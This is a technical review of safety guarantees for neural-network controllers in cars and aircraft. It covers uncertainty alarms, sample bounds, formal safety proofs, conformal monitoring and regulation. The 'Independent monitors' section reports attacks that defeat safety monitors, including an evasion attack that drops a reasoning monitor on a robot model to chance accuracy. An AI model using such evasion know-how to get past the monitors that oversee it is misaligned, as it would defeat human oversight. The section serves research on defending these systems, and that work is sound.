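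The experiments that supported the theory were flawed. Carbone's group reported that networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly under a strong attack. Feng and colleagues found coding errors that had weakened the attack. For example, numerical overflow had turned many gradients into zeros, so the attack had no direction to follow. After they corrected the errors, accuracy fell to 2.19%, and with mean-field inference it fell from a reported 93.8% to 0.07%.

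They also found errors in Smith and Gal's code, including faulty cropping of the noisy comparison images. With these errors fixed, uncertainty detected altered photographs no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. Feng's group does not dispute Carbone's theorem, but the corrected tests suggest that practical networks do not come close enough to meeting its conditions.

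### Independent monitors

A separate monitor helps if the attacker cannot fool it in the same way as they fool the controller. A distance score computed from the controller's features does not meet this condition. Ledda's group argues that such scores may be even easier to attack, because moving an input towards the centre of a wrong class both changes the prediction and lowers the distance.

A monitor that checks the model's own reasoning has a similar weakness. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested one that compares a robot model's written plan with its actions. When an attack swapped the object named in the text, the monitor detected it with an AUC of 0.996. Against an attack designed to evade the monitor, the AUC was 0.493, no better than chance. For attacks on the camera image, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.69.

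Physical knowledge provides better protection. *ConfGuard* checks each prediction of a machine's remaining life against the machine's history, which cut the success rate of one false-alarm attack from 100% to 14.2%. A simpler check that accepted any value between 0 and 125 cycles stopped none of these attacks before they did harm, because the false predictions stayed within that range. An attacker can still evade *ConfGuard* by lowering the prediction a little at a time, because each accepted value becomes part of the history used to check later ones. The test used an idealised version of this attacker, more powerful than a real one would be.

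For a car, a stored map could play this role. If the camera network predicts a bend where the map shows a straight road, the mismatch is a reason to slow down. An attack on the camera input cannot change a map made in advance.

Engineers can make the network itself harder to fool through adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data. Feng's group considers it the only practical defence that has remained effective against attacks of standard strength. The Bayesian versions they reviewed had been tested only for accuracy, so a team that uses one should also test it against attacks that raise or lower its reported uncertainty. Passing such a test shows only that the network resists the attacks the team tried, whereas a formal bound would cover every change to the input up to a given size.

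## What can be guaranteed about a monitored controller

Engineers can give three kinds of guarantee for a monitored controller. The weakest covers only the accuracy of an estimate, such as how close a decision confidence reading is to the value that unlimited weight samples would give. A stronger one covers how often the controller stays safe in a simulator. The strongest, a formal bound, covers every starting state in a region, including states that nobody has simulated. All three can carry the same figure, such as 95%, so it matters which one a developer means.

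### How many samples an estimate needs

Each weight sample's output either lies close enough to the chosen action or doesn't, so estimating decision confidence, the share that does, is like estimating the bias of a coin from repeated tosses. Michelmore and colleagues use a standard bound for this problem. The estimate is within $\theta$ of the true share with probability at least $1-\gamma$ if the number of samples satisfies

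$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\log\frac{2}{\gamma} .$$

For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, this gives $\log(40)/0.005$, or 738 samples. Halving the error takes four times as many.

With 128 samples, the guaranteed error is 0.12. The team set alarm levels of 0.7 for alerting the operator and 0.6 for braking. A reading of 0.65 could mean a true value anywhere from 0.53 to 0.77, so the correct response could be to brake, alert the operator or do nothing. The bound is cautious because it covers the worst case, but the usual normal approximation still gives an error of 0.08. For an ensemble of five, the guaranteed error is 0.61, which is too large to be useful.

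At the speeds Grewal's group measured, 738 full dropout passes would take about 260 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 3.5 metres. A network with distributions only on its last layers needs much less time.

The 95% applies to each frame separately. At 20 frames per second, it allows an average of one bad estimate every second. To keep all 72,000 estimates in an hour within 0.05 with 95% confidence, an engineer can divide $\gamma$ by 72,000, which raises the requirement to 2,975 samples per frame. The samples also have to be independent. Successive samples from a Markov chain resemble each other, so 738 of them contain less information than 738 independent samples.

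Drawing more samples does not correct an error in the weight distribution they come from. Suppose 95% of networks sampled with dropout agree with the chosen action, but only 50% of networks drawn from the exact posterior would. With 738 dropout passes, the estimated agreement will almost certainly lie between 0.90 and 1.00, even though the exact posterior would give 0.50.

### Probabilistic safety in a simulator

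To measure the safety of the driving itself, Michelmore's team define probabilistic safety as the probability that the car stays in a safe set of states $X$ at every step up to a time limit $T$:

$$\eta_{\text{safe}} = P\bigl(x_k \in X \text{ for all } k = 0, 1, \dots, T\bigr)$$

Here $x_k$ is the state of the car and its surroundings at step $k$. The same sample bound applies, with simulated runs in place of weight samples, so 738 runs give an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the alarm and fallback are on during the runs, the result covers the whole monitored system. The team used the measure this way in their obstacle test.

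They also used it to compare three kinds of Bayesian controller without an alarm. The car started about 10 metres before a roundabout in the CARLA simulator and had to take the first exit. CARLA's autopilot provided the training drives, all at noon in clear weather. The tests also included other weather and light conditions.

Mean-field variational inference was the most consistent, with an estimated safety probability of 0.91 across all conditions. Its main fault was veering into the centre lane of the roundabout. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached only 0.766, which the team blame on its wide variance. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training conditions. It scored 0.87 overall before the team included rain, and 0.58 afterwards. (The error margin is 0.05.)

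The method expected to come closest to the true posterior was less safe than a cruder approximation. A good posterior can improve an alarm without improving the controller's driving.

The dropout result also shows how much the safety probability depends on the test conditions. Even if dropout failed on every rainy run, at least about a third of the runs must have been in rain to lower the score from 0.87 to 0.58. In a town where it rains on a tenth of drives, the same controller would score at least 0.78. A safety probability therefore needs a description of its test conditions, and separate figures for each kind of weather are more useful than an average. Michelmore and colleagues suggest using low scores to decide where to collect more training data. They expected retraining in all weathers to fix the dropout controller, but did not test this.

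The guarantee applies to the simulator, and no number of runs can show that the simulator reproduces wet tarmac or a dirty lens correctly.

### Why rare failures need millions of runs

Suppose a controller completes $n$ independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a perfect record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

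$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.4% after 738 perfect runs, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million perfect runs, or nearly two years of simulated driving if each run lasts 20 seconds. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million runs. The earlier sample-size bound would require 1.8 trillion runs for an error of one in a million.

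Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, argue that even a 99.9% guarantee is too weak when millions of vehicles are on the road. In a fleet of one million, it would allow 1,000 cars to fail. Simulated runs also end after a fixed time, so they can't show that a system stays safe indefinitely. Lechner's group therefore looked for a proof of safety.

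### Safe sets of weights

A typical Bayesian controller cannot be safe in every case, because it draws its weights from a normal distribution, which gives some probability to every value, including values that cause a crash. Lechner and colleagues therefore allow each weight $w_i$ to differ from its mean $\mu_i$ by at most $\epsilon$, and the controller discards any weight sample outside these limits. They must then prove that every network within the limits is safe.

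For example, suppose a lane-keeping controller has a single weight $w$, and each steering correction changes the car's distance from the lane centre from $x$ to $(1-w)\,x$. At each step, the controller draws $w$ from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. About 0.6% of samples are negative and push the car outwards. If the controller accepts only values within two standard deviations of the mean, $w$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and every correction reduces the distance by at least 10%. A car that starts within 1 metre of the centre then always stays within 1 metre.

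The region within 1 metre is an invariant set. Such a set proves safety for an unlimited time if it meets three conditions:

- It contains every starting state.
- From any state in the set, any allowed weights lead to another state in the set.
- It contains no unsafe state.

For a neural controller, the invariant set can have a complicated shape, so Lechner's group train a second, ordinary network to describe it:

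1. The second network learns to output positive values for states inside the proposed set and negative values for states outside it.
2. A solver searches all states and all allowed weights for a violation of the three conditions.
3. If the solver finds a violation, the algorithm adds it to the training data and retrains the second network.
4. If the solver shows that no violation exists, the proof is complete. The algorithm then increases $\epsilon$ and tries again.

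The solver treats each ReLU unit as a switch that is either on or off. Multiplying an unknown weight by an unknown input would normally make the problem much harder. But the output $h$ of a ReLU unit is never negative, so when the weight is within $\epsilon$ of $\mu_i$, the product must lie between $(\mu_i-\epsilon)h$ and $(\mu_i+\epsilon)h$. The solver can handle both limits because they are linear in $h$.

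The team tested controllers with 16 hidden units. The table shows the largest limits they could prove safe, in standard deviations of the weights:

| System | State variables | First layer fixed | All layers Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Avoiding an approaching object | 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Each proof took less than 15 minutes. Without retraining on violations, the method succeeded in only one of the six cases. A failed search does not show that the weights are unsafe, because another invariant set might exist.

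Restricting the weights also affects an uncertainty alarm, because the samples agree more closely even though the controller has learned nothing new. If the weights are normally distributed, keeping each within 1.5 standard deviations of its mean reduces its variance by 45%, and keeping it within 0.5 reduces it by 92%. An engineer who wants both the proof and the alarm should steer with the restricted samples and measure disagreement among the unrestricted ones.

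The proof assumes the engineer knows the system's equations exactly and that no random disturbances act on the system. The controllers also received the exact state instead of a camera image. PilotNet, which has 250,000 weights and takes camera images as input, is far beyond what this method has handled.

### Reaching a goal safely in a learned model

A Bayesian neural network can also model the system when its equations are unknown. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, train one to predict the next state from the current state and action, while an ordinary neural network chooses the actions. They then calculate a reach-avoid certificate, which is a lower bound on the probability that the system reaches a goal region $G$ within $N$ steps and stays in a safe region $S$ until then.

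The calculation runs backwards from the last step. Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability of success from state $x$ at step $k$. It is 1 inside the goal. At the last step it is 0 everywhere else, and at earlier steps it is

$$V_k(x) = \int V_{k+1}(x')\,p(x' \mid x, u_k, \mathcal{D})\,dx' \qquad \text{for } x \text{ in } S,$$

where $u_k$ is the controller's action. The chance of success now is the average chance of success after the next move. This integral has no exact solution for a Bayesian neural network, so Wicker's group replace it with a cautious estimate:

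1. Divide the states into small cells. At the last step, give the goal cells a value of 1 and all others 0.
2. Move back one step. For each cell, draw weight samples and put a small box of similar weights around each one.
3. For each box, calculate a region that contains every state the system could reach from the cell, allowing for a set amount of noise.
4. Keep the box if every cell in that region has a value of at least $v$.
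5. Multiply $v$ by the posterior probability of all the kept boxes, and by the probability that the noise stays within the set amount. The result is the cell's new value.
6. Repeat until the first step.

For example, suppose the kept boxes hold 95% of the posterior and lead to cells with values of at least 0.9. If the noise in each of four state variables has a 99% chance of staying within range, the new value is $0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.99^4 \approx 0.82$.

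The bound can also guide the choice of actions. Wicker's group adjusted their controllers to increase it, then compared it with the success rate in 100 simulated runs of the same learned model. These results cover only states near the goal:

| System | Original: simulated | Original: certified | Adjusted: simulated | Adjusted: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding puck | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
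| Car among obstacles | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Hovercraft | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A controller with a low certified value is not necessarily dangerous. The hovercraft's original controller succeeded in every simulated run, but its certified value was only 0.67.

In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) tested the puck on three obstacle courses with a limit of 50 steps. The original controllers' certified bound, averaged over all states, was about 0.2 on each course. Choosing actions to increase the bound raised this average to between 0.60 and 0.79. Certification took about six hours on 90 processor cores.

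The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each of four variables into 10 parts gives 10,000 cells, and dividing each of 12 gives a trillion. The tests on larger systems therefore covered only a single step. The 2021 tests included a simulated robot car with 25 variables, and in 2023 the group reached 48 variables with a bound of about 0.5. These single-step results give little information about what happens over a whole journey.

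The certificate applies only to the approximate posterior used to compute it, so an overconfident model can get a better certificate. On one of the 2023 obstacle courses, the original controller's average bound was 0.40 with variational inference and 0.21 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The variational network had 5 to 10 times less epistemic uncertainty, and Wicker and colleagues note that variational inference tends to underestimate this uncertainty.

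The method also draws new weights at every step, although a real machine follows one fixed set of physical laws. Suppose 10% of the weight samples predict that a car drifts 10 centimetres towards the road edge at each step, and the rest predict no drift. With new weights at each step, the predicted probability of drifting a full metre in 10 steps is one in 10 billion. But the posterior gives a 10% probability that the real car drifts at every step, and such a car always drifts the full metre in 10 steps.

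### Later progress on proofs

Newer methods handle larger systems, mostly with ordinary networks. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, use graphics processors to compute regions that contain every state a system can reach. They tested systems with up to 72 dimensions and ran experiments on real hardware. Their guarantee holds only if the uncertainty stays within fixed limits, which an engineer would still have to justify.

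Methods that follow all reachable states usually cover only a limited time, because their approximation errors accumulate. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes how to avoid this limit by first proving that a certain set of actions keeps the system safe forever, then proving that the network always chooses an action from that set. Researchers have demonstrated this for aircraft collision avoidance.

Another approach uses a certificate function, which has a low value at the start and a high value at unsafe states. If its value tends to fall as the system moves, the system is unlikely to reach an unsafe state. In *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), a function with a value of at least $\beta$ at every unsafe state guarantees a success probability of at least $1 - 1/\beta$. A $\beta$ of 1,000 guarantees 99.9%, and a $\beta$ of one million limits the failure rate to one in a million, which would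 otherwise take three million test runs to establish. It is difficult to find such a function and prove that it meets the conditions everywhere.

In *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna and colleagues (2025) build a related certificate from posterior samples of an unknown system's equations, then test it on new samples. If it passes, it holds for the real system with high probability, even if some state variables are never measured. The method requires polynomial equations, and its probabilities are only as good as the prior. They illustrate it with one numerical simulation.

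A learned certificate can fail in states its training data did not cover, so some researchers check it during operation. The monitor in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) verifies only the region the system might enter soon, which takes much less computation than verifying every state. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) instead tests for statistical evidence that the system no longer behaves as the certificate requires. Either method could supplement a disagreement alarm, because a certificate can fail even when all the weight samples agree.

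These proofs assume that the controller knows the system's state, but a controller that relies on a camera has to estimate it. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, train a Bayesian network to infer which true states could have produced a given camera-based estimate. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of these states. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios where the original system had become unsafe, the correction kept 33 safe and increased travel time by an average of 2.8%. The safety argument would be much stronger if the set of possible states always contained the true one, but the researchers could check this only against data. They suggest that the remaining 12 failures may have occurred because the set missed the true state.

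### Conformal limits on alarm errors

Conformal prediction can limit the rate of false alarms without a model of the system. It takes the highest reading from each past successful run and ranks these readings to set the alarm threshold. Suppose the threshold is the 95th-lowest of 99 such readings. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest reading is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

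This argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the runs would not change their joint probability. Individual frames are not exchangeable because each one resembles the frame before it. *Neural Barriers* (2026) calls exchangeability a strong assumption for time series. Taking one maximum per run avoids treating overlapping stretches of a run as independent evidence. It also covers every moment of the run, including those the controller selects. *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026) points out that a guarantee for one fixed moment could fail at exactly the moments a controller chooses.

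The 5% is an average over all the sets of calibration runs the engineer might have recorded. With 99 runs per set, about one set in 20 gives a true rate above 9%. Stricter limits also need more data, at least 99 runs for a limit of 1% and at least 999,999 for a limit of one in a million.

To limit missed failures instead of false alarms, an engineer needs recordings of failures. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses this approach for a robot that can spill a bottle, setting the monitor's threshold from the actions that caused spills in recorded runs. If new runs are exchangeable with those, the monitor accepts a spill-causing action with probability at most $\alpha$. The guarantee covers only the decision to switch to the fallback, which could still cause a spill.

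Changing the controller, the weather or the task can break the exchangeability assumption. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a robot alarm on familiar tasks and acknowledges that the assumption holds only approximately on new ones. The guarantee is thus weakest in unfamiliar situations, where engineers most want an alarm. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) suggests relaxing the assumption with weighted conformal prediction, which can give more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new conditions. But this requires knowing how the conditions differ, and no weighting helps if the calibration runs contain nothing like them. An attacker who chooses inputs to defeat the alarm also breaks the assumption.

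### What aviation and road rules ask for

Aviation authorities are still developing rules for learned components. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026.

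EASA's approach covers trustworthiness analysis, assurance of the learned component, human factors and measures against the remaining safety risks. Developers have to define the component's operating conditions, which for a camera system might include the weather and the time of day. A run-time monitor can then check whether the aircraft is still within those conditions. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to translate assumptions about the whole system into evidence about its neural networks.

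*CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, which makes neural-network avionics, includes out-of-distribution inputs and the validation of uncertainty estimates in its safety assessment. It also examines run-time monitoring for a system that detects other aircraft.

The industry's standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324, is behind schedule. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on December 31, 2026.

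UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, specifies how the car must behave but does not prescribe an uncertainty measure. When the system reaches its limits, it must ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop. An uncertainty alarm could trigger the takeover request, but the manufacturer would need evidence that it does so early enough for the driver to respond.
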